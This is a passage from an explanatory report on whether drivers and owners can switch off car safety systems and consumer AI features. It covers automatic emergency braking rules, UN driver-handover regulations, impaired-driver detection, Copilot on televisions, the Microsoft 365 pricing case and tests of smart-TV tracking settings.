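| Lane keeping (EU) | Yes, with no more than 50 newtons at the wheel | Only if the maker provides a way, with at least two actions | No |
| Emergency braking (EU) | Yes | Only by a sequence of actions | No |
| Event data recorder (EU) | It does not affect driving | No | No |
| Emergency braking (US standard, not yet applicable) | The standard has no requirement | No, apart from the exceptions above | No |

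Mistaken braking is more serious when the driver cannot switch the system off. The standard limits how strongly a car may brake for something that is not a hazard. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The test is useful because radar can mistake flat metal for an obstacle, but a test track has few of the shadows, bridges and parked vans that a car passes in ordinary driving.

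Car makers objected to the rule from the start, as *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts. The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024. That November NHTSA clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and denied the other requests. John Bozzella, the group's president, called this a "disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and raise prices without really improving safety. The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

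The deadline is still 1 September 2029 for most makers, but it may move. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* is titled as if the extension were final, but the public has 60 days to comment before the agency can decide. NHTSA cites early tests in which 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on mistaken braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, so it evidently considers that question unsettled.

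Safety groups oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) criticises it, and Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group calling the decision "particularly confounding" when the same department is hurrying self-driving cars onto the road. Those cars also depend on automatic braking. Even the original deadline disappointed David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, who thought the long wait was unnecessary (Carrier Management, 2024).

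NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year, according to Harris and colleagues. At that rate, a two-year delay would result in at least 720 more deaths. The actual number would probably be smaller, because almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking and makers may improve it without a deadline. The makers' argument for more time is strongest for night driving, where existing systems also need the most improvement. Harkey said IIHS research had found that pedestrian systems performed poorly in the dark.

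### Handing control back to the driver

Emergency braking acts for a second or two and then leaves the driver in charge. Other systems drive for minutes at a time, so the rules have to cover how the driver takes back control. Two UN regulations, which Europe and many countries elsewhere apply, handle this differently because they assign the driver different roles.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. The driver can override the system at any time with the ordinary controls. The car monitors the driver's attention and gives increasingly insistent warnings if it wanders. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop.

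UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take back control. The original version, in force since 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130. The function is off each time the car starts, whereas emergency braking must be on. This difference makes sense because a driver who forgot to turn on emergency braking would lose protection without noticing, while forgetting lane keeping only means driving the car oneself.

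Under Regulation 157, a driver can take over by braking harder than the car is braking, or by turning the wheel with more than a set force. The force threshold prevents a knee or a sleeve from switching off the automation by accident. However, the car may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. A factory emergency stop never has such an exception and doesn't need one, because stopping a conveyor rarely causes a crash, whereas a driver who wakes startled and wrenches the wheel on a motorway could well cause one.

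When the automation reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows in its lane, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour (36.1 metres per second), the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking, using the formula v² / (2a). It therefore stops more than half a kilometre from where it was when the request began.

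The 10-second limit is a compromise. A driver who has been reading needs time to look up, find the wheel and understand the traffic, and a shorter limit would cause more needless stops on motorways. But the car has to keep driving competently for the whole period, even when it has asked for help because something has gone wrong, so a severe failure may force it to stop sooner. Stopping in a live lane can be dangerous if a lorry is approaching from behind, though it is better than continuing with nobody in control.

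The Council of the European Union listed both regulations among those the UN's vehicle forum could amend in June 2026.

That forum also adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June. They set common safety requirements and a shared way of checking them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules rely on a safety case, which is an argument the maker prepares and backs with evidence, and on the company's system for managing safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The text, draft Regulation 185, reached the Secretary-General on 28 July, and countries have six months to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026). It therefore can't take effect before late January 2027. The rules cover buses, lorries and small four-wheeled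 vehicles as well as cars (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

When a driverless system is active, the people in the car are passengers, and some cars will have no controls for them to use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on an earlier draft, explains that an active system performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving, such as timing a lane change and turning the wheel to make it. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported. NHTSA (2026) later gave the public another 30 days to comment on the proposal, which would separate the brake rules for vehicles with and without manual controls.

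A passenger who can't drive probably shouldn't have a brake pedal, since braking in the wrong place could cause a collision. But passengers may see things the car doesn't detect, such as smoke from under a seat or someone's coat caught in the door. They need a way to ask the car to stop as soon as it safely can, one they can find on their first ride.

### A stop that the driver doesn't know about

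The brake pedal is in the same place in every car, and most drivers have used it thousands of times. A replacement will have neither advantage at first. The start button, which replaces the key in many cars, shows how hard it is to design a new control. An accidental touch should not shut down the engine while the car is moving, but the driver should be able to shut it down if the accelerator jams. A maker can meet both needs by requiring a long press, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

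If the driver must hold the button for three seconds to stop the engine, a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels 100 metres during the press. A driver who doesn't know about the long press could travel much farther. A short press turns the engine off when the car is parked, so a frightened driver will probably try the same on the road. When nothing happens, the driver may press again several times, or conclude that the button doesn't work while the car is moving. If it takes 15 seconds to discover the long press, the car travels another 500 metres with the engine pulling.

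A long-press stop would work every time in an engineer's tests, but it is of little use to a driver who has never needed it, especially someone in a rented or borrowed car who has never opened the manual. ISO's principle that nobody should have to weigh up an emergency stop before using it depends on people already knowing how to use it, and a long press does not meet that condition.

Carmakers could reduce the problem by designing the stop button for how frightened people act. The button could respond to several quick presses as well as to one long press, because both are unlikely to happen by accident. The dashboard could show "hold to stop the engine" after the first short press. A common rule for all makers would help most, because drivers could then use what they learned in one car when driving another. The driver would still need to brake and steer while the engine shuts down. Shifting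 into neutral may be better because it disconnects the engine from the wheels and leaves the power steering on.

### Should drivers be able to switch off safety systems?

Most of the household functions that owners want to disable mainly affect the household. Emergency braking and speed assistance also protect people outside the car, such as pedestrians, who can't choose the settings or know whether the systems are on. Drivers have to put up with every needless beep, while the benefit often goes to someone else, so if the choice is left to them, they will probably switch these systems off more often than is good for everyone.

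This is a good argument for limiting the off switch, but it depends on the system working well. A system that brakes for shadows can endanger the people in the car behind, who didn't choose it either. Drivers may also have information that the system lacks. The European Union accepted this for speed assistance. Under Recital 11 of its Regulation (reproduced in the legal database Lexaris), drivers should be able to switch it off when bad weather or conflicting road markings cause false warnings.

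Such errors can be frequent even in a car that meets the rules. The European Commission requires the car to determine the correct speed limit for at least 90 percent of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80 percent on each type of road. A car that just passed could be wrong for 3 kilometres of a 30-kilometre commute, or for one kilometre in five in town. Not every mistake produces a false warning, because the car may also overestimate the limit. But the mistakes recur on the same stretches of road, and a driver who hears a false warning at the same junction every morning will soon learn how to switch it off.

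A safety system can't prevent crashes when drivers switch it off. If a lane-keeping system prevents 40 percent of a certain kind of crash when it is on, but intervenes so often that half of all drivers switch it off, it prevents only 20 percent overall. A system that intervenes less often and prevents 25 percent would prevent more crashes if everyone left it on. Makers and regulators who judge the two systems only by their performance on a test track would wrongly choose the first.

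The European Commission followed this logic for lane keeping. Drivers may legally cross dashed lines, and a car can't easily tell whether they mean to. Needless interventions might prompt drivers to switch the system off, so the rules require the car to steer back at solid lines but only to warn at dashed ones. This deliberately gives up some protection, since a sleepy driver who drifts across a dashed line into the next lane gets a warning but may get no help with the steering.

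The speed assistance rules involve a similar trade-off. The warning sound starts after 6 seconds if the driver is slightly above the limit, and after 3 seconds at 130 percent of the limit. The rules cap the sound at 5 seconds, even if the driver keeps speeding, expressly to limit annoyance. Pedal vibration may last up to 12 seconds. Carmakers must keep the speed-limit function reliable for 14 years after they build the car and offer free map updates for the first seven. An old map would cause more false warnings as councils changed the limits.

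Safety campaigners wanted speed assistance to be harder to switch off. ETSC's *Annex to Delegated act ISA*, a draft of the rules with the council's edits, would have required a sequence of actions to switch it off, fully or partly. The final text dropped that requirement. This seems reasonable for a system that acts on almost every trip and is allowed to be wrong for a tenth of the distance. Making it harder to switch off would mostly have inconvenienced drivers because of the car's mistakes.

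The speed assistance rules oblige makers to report the share of time or distance that people drive with the system on and off, and how often they exceed the limit the car has detected. Makers must separate the figures for sound, vibration, pedal resistance and automatic speed control. The separate figures can show which kind of feedback drivers tolerate, which matters more for the next version of the rules than a single switch-off rate. The approval authorities had to pass the totals to the Commission from July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years.

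However, makers may collect these data from their own test cars or from customers who volunteer. Volunteers may speed less and leave the system on more than other drivers do, so the reported rates could be too favourable. Cars that come in for routine service might be a better source, if mechanics recorded the settings. But the system turns back on at each start, so those records would still miss drivers who disable it on every trip.

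The case for removing the off switch is strongest for emergency braking. It acts rarely, it often protects someone outside the car, and few drivers have a good reason to disable it on an ordinary road. If it brakes by mistake only once in several years, most people will never look for the switch. That is a reason to require a low rate of mistaken braking before removing the switch, and NHTSA is now asking for the data it would need to determine that rate. The European compromise is safer while that rate remains uncertain. It makes the driver take several steps to turn the system off, and the system turns back on at the next start. A requirement to show that the car doesn't brake needlessly in normal traffic would make it safer still.

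### Cars that refuse an impaired driver

Section 24220 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directs NHTSA to write a safety standard for technology that detects an impaired driver. Supporters call the provision the HALT Drunk Driving Act. *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act* (Dingell and Lujan, 2025), written by two members of Congress, describes the provision as requiring new passenger vehicles to detect impairment or to prevent an intoxicated person from operating the vehicle. Such a function could stop people from driving at all, whereas the dispute over emergency braking is about whether drivers can switch off a function that helps them.

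The law requires passive detection, so the driver doesn't have to blow into a tube or do anything else. A car might measure alcohol in the cabin air or through the skin of a finger on the start button, or it might detect drifting and slow reactions. If it found signs of impairment, it would have to prevent or limit the car's operation. "Limit" could allow something milder than preventing the car from starting, such as a low top speed, but the standard would have to define it.

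Critics call this a "kill switch", and some fear that the government could turn off cars remotely. CarPro's *The Truth About the Proposed Vehicle Kill Switch* points out that the law does not authorise this. Detection and refusal could both happen inside the car, without a network connection. The law neither creates nor prevents makers' ability to immobilise cars remotely.

The better objection is that the system could make mistakes. CBT News' *Government kill switch in your next car*, an opinion article for the car trade, argues that the system is not comparable to a seat belt because it could stop people from driving based on an assumption, before they had done anything wrong. The article also warned that the technology would become standard equipment from the 2026 model year, but this could not happen because NHTSA had not issued a standard.

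Even a small error rate would stop many sober drivers. If drivers make 3 million trips a day in a million cars, and one trip in 200 begins with an impaired driver, there are 15,000 impaired trips a day. A system that catches 95 percent of them stops 14,250. If it also wrongly refuses 1 percent of sober drivers, it stops 29,850 sober trips, so about two in three refusals are mistakes. To reduce the mistakes to about 300 a day, the system could wrongly refuse only one sober driver in 10,000. Some of those 300 people might be driving to a hospital or escaping a fire.

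An emergency override would help people in an emergency, but a drunk driver could use it too. This conflict between safety and control is worse than usual because the people the law aims to stop are the least reliable judges of an emergency. A car could allow a short drive at low speed with its hazard lights on, which would let a family escape a fire but discourage a long drunken journey. The word "limit" in the law seems to permit such a design.

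This technology could save many more lives than better emergency braking. The *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, cites an IIHS estimate that the technology would save more than 10,100 lives a year once all new cars have it, about 28 times NHTSA's lower bound for its braking standard. The estimate depends on reliable detection and on drivers not finding ways to defeat it. Even if the true figure were a quarter as high, few other changes to cars could save as many people.

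NHTSA missed the 2024 deadline for the standard and still has not written it. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the agency told Congress that it was still working on a rule that would meet the legal tests for vehicle safety standards. Among other things, a standard must be practicable and objective, which is difficult for a technology that nobody sells yet. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), which the agency sent in February 2026, again describes alcohol as a leading cause of road deaths.

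Opponents have not repealed the law either. On 22 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie that would have defunded the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026). CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reported that a repeal bill was still in committee, that no commercially available technology met the requirement for passive detection, and that there was no clear timeline for a rule. Kelley Blue Book's *NHTSA’s New ‘Kill Switch’ Law Approaches Key Deadline* gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the law's expected start. That seems too early, since makers would need a finished standard and time to build cars that meet it.

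A 2019 EU regulation requires new vehicles to make it easy to install an alcohol interlock, which stops the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but it doesn't require the interlock itself. A court or a bus company can demand one for particular drivers. New vehicles must also warn drivers who seem drowsy or distracted, without taking control away from them.

The European rules for those warnings also address part of the American worry about surveillance. The system may not continuously record or keep data beyond what it needs for its purpose, must delete the data immediately after processing, and may never make them available to third parties. Congress or NHTSA could adopt the same limits for impaired-driver detection. The limits would not make detection more accurate, but if a car wrongly refused to let someone drive, that person would not have to worry that an insurer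 would find out.

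## Can owners refuse AI features in televisions, assistants and software?

Owners can refuse many of the AI features in televisions, phones and office software, but they may have to change several settings, and a refusal can cover less than they expect. The safety argument for restricting off switches in cars hardly applies to most of these products, because removing a chatbot doesn't physically endanger anyone. Vargas (2026), in *You can stop using AI*, reports a British survey in which people were deliberately limiting their use of AI, while most thought that avoiding it had become difficult or impossible.

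### Hiding, disabling, removing and refusing data use

Hiding a feature only hides its icon or button, so anyone who finds another way to open the feature can still use it. Disabling a feature leaves its software on the product, while removing it deletes the software. An owner can also keep using a feature but refuse the use of their data, for example by telling a chatbot company not to train its models on their conversations.

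The right choice depends on the user's objection to the feature. Hiding the assistant is enough for someone who dislikes a crowded screen, but someone who writes confidential letters may want it disabled so that nobody can send it a letter by accident. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from an American digital rights group, separates avoiding AI tools from refusing training, because people who like an AI feature may still not want a company to train on their work.

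Refusing to let a company train on personal data also leaves some privacy risks in place. Kaspersky, a security software company with a commercial interest in such worries, warns that AI assistants can read a person's documents, chats and visited websites, and that a leak of this data could be catastrophic. A company that doesn't train on the data may still store it, so it could still leak. The British consumer organisation Which? covers the training settings in *How to stop AI chatbots from using your data*, but recommends sharing only what a task needs as the safest approach.

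The table shows what owners can do about some current features. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant. Recall, which runs on some Windows computers, saves snapshots of a person's activity so they can later find things they have seen.

| Feature | What the owner can do | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot icon on LG televisions | Delete it | Removed | The icon was only a link to a website |
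| Copilot app in Windows 11 | Uninstall it | Removed | This may fail on some versions of Windows, and Notepad has a separate Copilot |
| Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Untick "Enable Copilot" | Disabled | The owner must do this in each program on each computer |
| Recall in Windows 11 | Turn off "Save snapshots" | Disabled | The owner has to delete existing snapshots separately |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Turn off all or part of it | Disabled | New AI features can arrive in an automatic update |
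| Training on chatbot conversations | Turn off the training setting | Data use refused | The company still receives what the user types |

The steps for Office and Recall come from Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life* (Which?, October 2026). Which? members ask its technical advisers how to remove Copilot from the Office programs far more often than any other AI feature. Someone who uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on a laptop and a desktop has to untick the Copilot box six times. People who sign in with a work or school account may not see the box, because their organisation controls the setting.

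Recall is off unless the user turns it on while setting up the computer. This is a better default than Copilot's, but Morgan notes that people can easily agree to Recall without realising what it does. A new owner clicking through a dozen set-up screens to reach the desktop gives little thought to any of them.

Some versions of Windows 11 integrate Copilot so closely that uninstalling it might not work, according to the online guide *Removing Intrusive AI from stuff*. The guide suggests turning Copilot off in the taskbar settings, which probably hides it more than it disables it. Apple's control is simpler because owners can turn off Apple Intelligence entirely or keep the parts they like.

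Updates can add AI features before the owner has a chance to refuse them. *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, 2026) describes an iPhone owner, Colette, whose phone updated overnight. By morning it was showing poor AI summaries above text conversations and suggesting replies. "I didn't want any of them," Colette said. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University, expected that settings to disable the features existed but were "somewhere buried". It is unconfirmed whether every choice in the table survives an update, so owners may need to check their settings after each one.

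### Copilot on LG and Samsung televisions

LG and Samsung promoted Copilot for their televisions at the 2025 CES consumer electronics trade show. The assistant could answer questions about programmes and recommend films. Microsoft's *A smarter way to talk to your TV*, the August announcement for Samsung's sets, promised that Copilot would be free and would turn the television into "your most personal and helpful companion".

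Samsung built Copilot into its 2025 televisions and monitors. Viewers talk to it by holding down the microphone button on the remote, and they can use it without signing in to a Microsoft account. Samsung's help page on Copilot lists four places to open it but has no instructions for removing it.

LG's version caused the larger dispute. A software update put a Copilot icon on the home screens of televisions that people already owned. Owners could hide the icon but couldn't delete it, according to Thurrott's *LG to Make Microsoft Copilot App on its Smart TVs Fully Removable*. TechBriefly's *LG to allow Copilot shortcut removal on smart TVs* reported in December 2025 that a complaint on Reddit had received over 36,000 upvotes. The complaint got LG's attention, but the number is poor evidence of how many owners minded, because an upvote takes one click and doesn't require owning an LG television.

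LG replied that it had not installed an app. Its spokesperson Chris De Maria told Tom's Hardware that the icon opened Copilot's website in the television's browser, and that the microphone stayed off unless the user gave permission (*LG responds swiftly to user backlash*). He also promised that owners would be able to delete the icon, but gave no date. *Microsoft to end Copilot support on LG, Samsung smart TVs* (Keys, 2026) reports that LG later changed its software to allow this.

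If LG's description is accurate, the icon was no worse for privacy than a bookmark. But then LG also had no technical reason to prevent owners from deleting it, since a television doesn't need a bookmark to work. The complaint about clutter was therefore much stronger than the complaint about surveillance.

In late October 2026, LG told owners in an on-screen notice that Microsoft was ending Copilot on all televisions. LG wrote that the feature was "no longer available" but also that it "may stop functioning shortly", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft is killing Copilot on all smart TVs*, so owners could hardly tell whether it still worked. Microsoft then set the end date at 1 December, according to Oficina da Net's *Microsoft confirma fim do Copilot nas TVs Samsung e LG; veja quando*.

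Complaints led LG to let owners delete the icon, but they may have had less to do with the withdrawal. Microsoft gave no reason for it, and Windows Central cites both the backlash and Microsoft's new focus on business customers. If Microsoft no longer wants a consumer assistant, it might have dropped the television version even without complaints.

Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers, so an LG owner could delete only the link to it, while Microsoft could withdraw the assistant itself, including from people who liked it. Those who dislike AI on televisions have gained little, because other assistants remain. Stinson (2026), in *There's One Less AI Assistant Invading Your TV After Microsoft's Change*, lists Apple's Siri AI, Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini among the assistants that companies have added or will add to their television products.

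### The Microsoft 365 subscriptions

Copilot was free for television owners, but it came with a price rise for subscribers to Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word and Excel. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over how it told customers about the change. The case concerns about 2.7 million people with home subscriptions that renewed automatically, according to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*.

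Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024. The yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family. In two emails and a blog post, Microsoft allegedly gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also choose a "Classic" plan, which kept the existing features, without Copilot, at the old price.

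Subscribers could find the Classic plans only by opening the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account and selecting "Cancel subscription", after which the offer appeared on the next page. The ACCC gives the example of a customer who bought the Personal plan in April 2024. Microsoft emailed the customer in January 2025 to announce the AI features and the new price, and emailed again a week before renewal to repeat the price. The customer then paid A$159 without knowing that the A$109 plan existed.

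Customers who depended on Word and their online storage had no reason to click "Cancel subscription", so they were less likely to find the Classic plan than those willing to lose both, even if they wanted to save A$50. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plans to keep more people on the expensive ones. Microsoft first responded that it was reviewing the regulator's claims, according to iTnews' *ACCC accuses Microsoft of misleading 2.7 million Australians over M365 fees*.

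If all 2.7 million customers had renewed for one year at the higher price, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra, depending on how many had each plan. The loss would be smaller, since some customers wanted Copilot and others cancelled. The sum also affects the possible penalty, because the maximum for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained from it, whichever is greater. If a court can't determine the benefit, it can use 30 percent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach instead. The ACCC also asked for compensation for customers.

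Regulators elsewhere have reacted differently to the same practice. New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a complaint from the country's consumer organisation, according to Gelling's *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* (2025). The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in 2026 but has made no finding, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*. Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* also mentions an Italian investigation of Microsoft 365 prices.

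In Britain, subscribers got Copilot at no extra cost until their current subscription period ended. Microsoft then automatically moved them to a more expensive plan unless they acted (Slaughter and May, *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*). The plan with Copilot costs £84.99 and the Classic plan £59.99 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). A free period lets people try a feature before they pay for it, but customers who ignore their emails start paying for it without deciding to.

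### What consumer law can and cannot do

The Australian and British regulators argue that customers should have known about the plan without AI that Microsoft already had, not that Microsoft must offer one. If Microsoft had never created the Classic plans and had announced the price rise honestly, the ACCC would have had no basis for its main allegation, but customers would have had less choice. A company that wanted to avoid such a lawsuit could therefore drop the cheaper plan instead of advertising it. The ACCC warns that the plans and their prices are entirely under Microsoft's control.

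The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 works in a similar way. It prohibits misleading statements and the omission of information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or providing it too late counts as an omission. This rule fits well when a company shows a cheaper plan only after a customer has begun to cancel, but it is a poor fit for an unwanted icon on a television, because the owner has already bought the set and the icon doesn't deceive anyone about what it is.

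Two other EU laws, both from 2019, deal with whether a product conforms to its contract. The Sale of Goods Directive requires physical products that contain software, such as televisions, to match the contract and have the qualities a buyer can reasonably expect. If an AI feature made a television too slow to change channels properly, the owner might have a claim, but an extra icon does not make the television work less well. Any claim would be against the seller, often a shop that has no control over the maker's software.

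This law may do more for people who wanted Copilot than for those who didn't, because a seller's or maker's advertising helps determine what a buyer can expect. Someone who chose a television for its advertised AI assistant has a better argument if the assistant disappears than an owner who never wanted one has if it is added.

The Digital Content Directive covers software and online services that people buy separately, including subscriptions. A provider that changes a service more than is needed to keep it in conformity with the contract must have a valid reason stated in the contract, inform the customer clearly, and not charge extra for the change. If the change harms the customer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the customer can usually end the contract free of charge within 30 days. This right doesn't apply if the provider lets the customer keep the unmodified service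 at no extra cost and it still conforms to the contract.

That exception gives providers a reason to keep offering a version without AI, but a fairly weak one, because a customer would first have to show that the new feature made the service worse. A row of buttons that the customer can ignore probably doesn't meet that condition. The ban on extra charges may also do little to prevent a price rise that begins only when a subscription renews.

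New subscription rules in Britain will require reminders before renewal and an easier way to cancel. TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions* gives spring 2027 as their start date. Easier cancellation alone would not have solved the problem with the Classic plans, since a customer who could cancel with one click might never have reached the page that offered them. For the rules to solve it, the renewal reminder would have to mention the cheaper plan.

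The European Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act to address problems such as manipulative design and subscriptions that are hard to leave. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act is unlikely to help anyone soon. A ban on manipulative design could apply to companies that show a cheaper plan only to customers who start to cancel, but the Act would not require an off switch for AI unless lawmakers added that requirement.

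### Consent, price and clutter

Consumer advocates object that people never asked for these features. Lensen calls it unfair to force AI on people who are morally opposed to it. Disabling Copilot in Word only partly solves the problem for them if they still pay for it. The Classic plan also let customers avoid paying for Copilot, which made it a fuller way to refuse than any tick box in the program.

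The argument about consent is weaker when a feature does nothing until someone chooses it. An LG owner could ignore the icon, and the browser still needed permission to use the microphone. But the owner had paid for the television, and LG gave part of its screen to another company's service without asking. LG came close to conceding this objection when it decided to let owners delete the icon.

Price is an objection only where the maker charges for the feature. It is the strongest objection to the Microsoft 365 change but doesn't apply to the televisions. Clutter can make a product harder to use for people who rely on everything staying in the same place. An older person who knows how to print a letter in Word, for example, may get lost when new buttons appear. Which? receives many requests for help with this from its members, though these may overstate how common the problem is, because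 people who ask for help are more likely than others to have had trouble.

### The makers' reasons

Makers often argue that AI is part of a product's design and can't easily be removed. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, agrees that some features are impossible to avoid, although people can disable others or see them less often. The makers' argument can be sound when a function depends entirely on AI, as speech recognition does. It doesn't apply to LG's icon, which was a link, or to Word, where one tick box turns Copilot off and the rest of the program still works.

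Supporting two versions also costs money, because each version needs testing. If ten features each have their own on/off switch, the program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. A single switch for all AI features creates only two, so the maker can test both thoroughly. The cost of testing is therefore a good argument against dozens of separate settings, but a much weaker one against a single switch.

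Microsoft has also shown that it can support more than one version. It sold the Classic and Copilot plans at the same time, and it lets organisations remove the Copilot app from their computers. According to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026), removal works only if the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot is also installed, the user did not install the Copilot app, and nobody has opened the app in the last 28 days. These conditions limit the policy to removing duplicates, and opening the app once by accident could keep it on a computer for another 28 days.

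The 28-day rule is a sensible one for makers to offer households. If nobody has opened an assistant after a month, the television could display a prompt offering to remove it. People who use the assistant would keep it, and others would answer only one question. The maker should then respect that answer in the next update.

The best argument for leaving AI features on by default is that many people never open the settings, so those who would benefit from a feature may never discover it if it is off. For instance, a person with poor eyesight might find it much easier to ask for a film aloud than to search for it with a remote control. Samsung's examples include a recap that stops before the episode the viewer has reached, which would be useful to someone returning to a drama series after a year.

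This is a reason to show people a feature once, but not to keep it on the screen after they have declined it. The television case also suggests that makers can overestimate the benefit. The Windows Central reporter didn't know anyone who had actively used Copilot on a television, and Thurrott found that the LG version didn't work very well. Two technology sites are a small sample, but Microsoft had the usage figures and decided to end the service.

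### What a right to switch AI off would have to settle

Lawmakers who wanted to give owners a right to switch AI off would first have to define AI. Televisions can use it to sharpen pictures, and email services can use it to catch spam. Few people who complain about Copilot want to lose these functions, and a switch that turned off everything might also remove speech recognition that a disabled owner depends on. A law could instead cover only features that hold conversations or that write and summarise text, which are what owners complain about in most of these cases. Makers would then have a reason to call a new assistant something else, so the definition should depend on what the feature does and not on its name.

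The law would also have to cover features that don't exist yet. If a switch turned off only the features present when the owner used it, someone like Colette would have to use it again after every major update. A better rule would keep new AI features off for anyone who had already refused the existing ones. The maker could still announce a new feature once and let the owner turn it on.

Price would be the hardest part to regulate. Turning off Copilot in Word does not remove the A$50 it added to the subscription price. If the law required a discount for everyone who turned AI off, regulators would have to decide how much of a price rise was due to AI and how much to other improvements. Microsoft justified its increase partly by the value it had added over the past decade, according to its blog post. A simpler rule would require any company that sells a version without AI to show that version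 and its price beside the AI version in every renewal notice. Subscription Insider similarly advises companies to explain whether customers can keep their existing service without the added features. Companies might respond to such a rule by withdrawing the cheaper version, so lawmakers could also require them to keep it available to existing customers for a year or two.

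## Does the off setting end listening, watching and sending?

Owners who switch off an AI feature usually have to take the maker's word that it has stopped. A television that no longer identifies programmes, for example, looks the same as one that still does. Researchers can check some of these settings by recording what a product sends over the network. In 2026, the settings on three large television brands passed this check. For the other models, the testers mostly couldn't tell whether the settings worked.

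### How a television recognises what is on screen

Many televisions use automatic content recognition, or ACR, to identify what people watch. The television samples the picture at intervals, turns each sample into a compact "fingerprint" and sends it to a server that looks for a match, much as the Shazam app identifies a song. Because ACR works on the picture, it can also identify content from a games console or laptop plugged into the set.

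Makers use the results to target advertising, which can earn them more than the hardware does. Wood (2026), in *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch*, gives the example of Vizio, which had a negative gross profit on devices but made money on advertising and services. Such a maker has a strong reason to want owners to leave the setting on.

### The RTINGS tests

*Testing Smart TV Tracking* (Côté, 2026) describes how the product-testing site RTINGS examined ten televisions, a smart monitor and four streaming devices. The testers reset each device to its factory state and set it up as a buyer would. They then copied all its network traffic to a computer running Wireshark, which records and inspects such traffic. If a device had a setting for automatic content recognition (ACR), they made one recording with the setting on and another with it off. They repeated this with built-in apps, USB videos,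 consoles and other HDMI sources, and while the device was idle.

| Television | Name of the ACR setting | Traffic after opting out |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung S95F | Viewing Information Services | Regular bursts to an ACR server stopped |
| Sony Bravia 8 II | Samba Interactive TV | Identifiable traffic stopped or changed sharply |
| LG G5 | Viewing Information Agreement | Identifiable traffic stopped or changed sharply |
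| TCL QM8K | Interactive Service | No clear difference |
| Vizio VQD65R-10 | Viewing Data | Testers could not isolate ACR traffic |
| Hisense 32A4NV | Enhanced Viewing Service | Testers could not isolate ACR traffic |

The Samsung result was clear because one of the servers had "samsungacr" in its name. The TCL television contacted the same servers about as much whether the setting was on or off. This doesn't show that TCL ignores the setting, since the servers that receive the fingerprints may also handle other traffic.

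With recognition on, the LG television sent regular bursts of data even while idle on the home screen. The bursts became larger and much more frequent when the testers played a PS5 game or browsed the web on a connected laptop. Someone who reads email on the television through a laptop may therefore have more reason to turn recognition off than someone who only watches Netflix.

*Watching TV with the Second-Party* (2024), an earlier academic audit of two brands, also examined ACR traffic from the outside. Opting out appeared to stop the traffic, according to SecurityWeek, and signing in or out of an account made no difference. The researchers found that ACR ran during free, ad-supported streaming in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, so a test in one country may not apply to the same television in another.

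### What refusal costs

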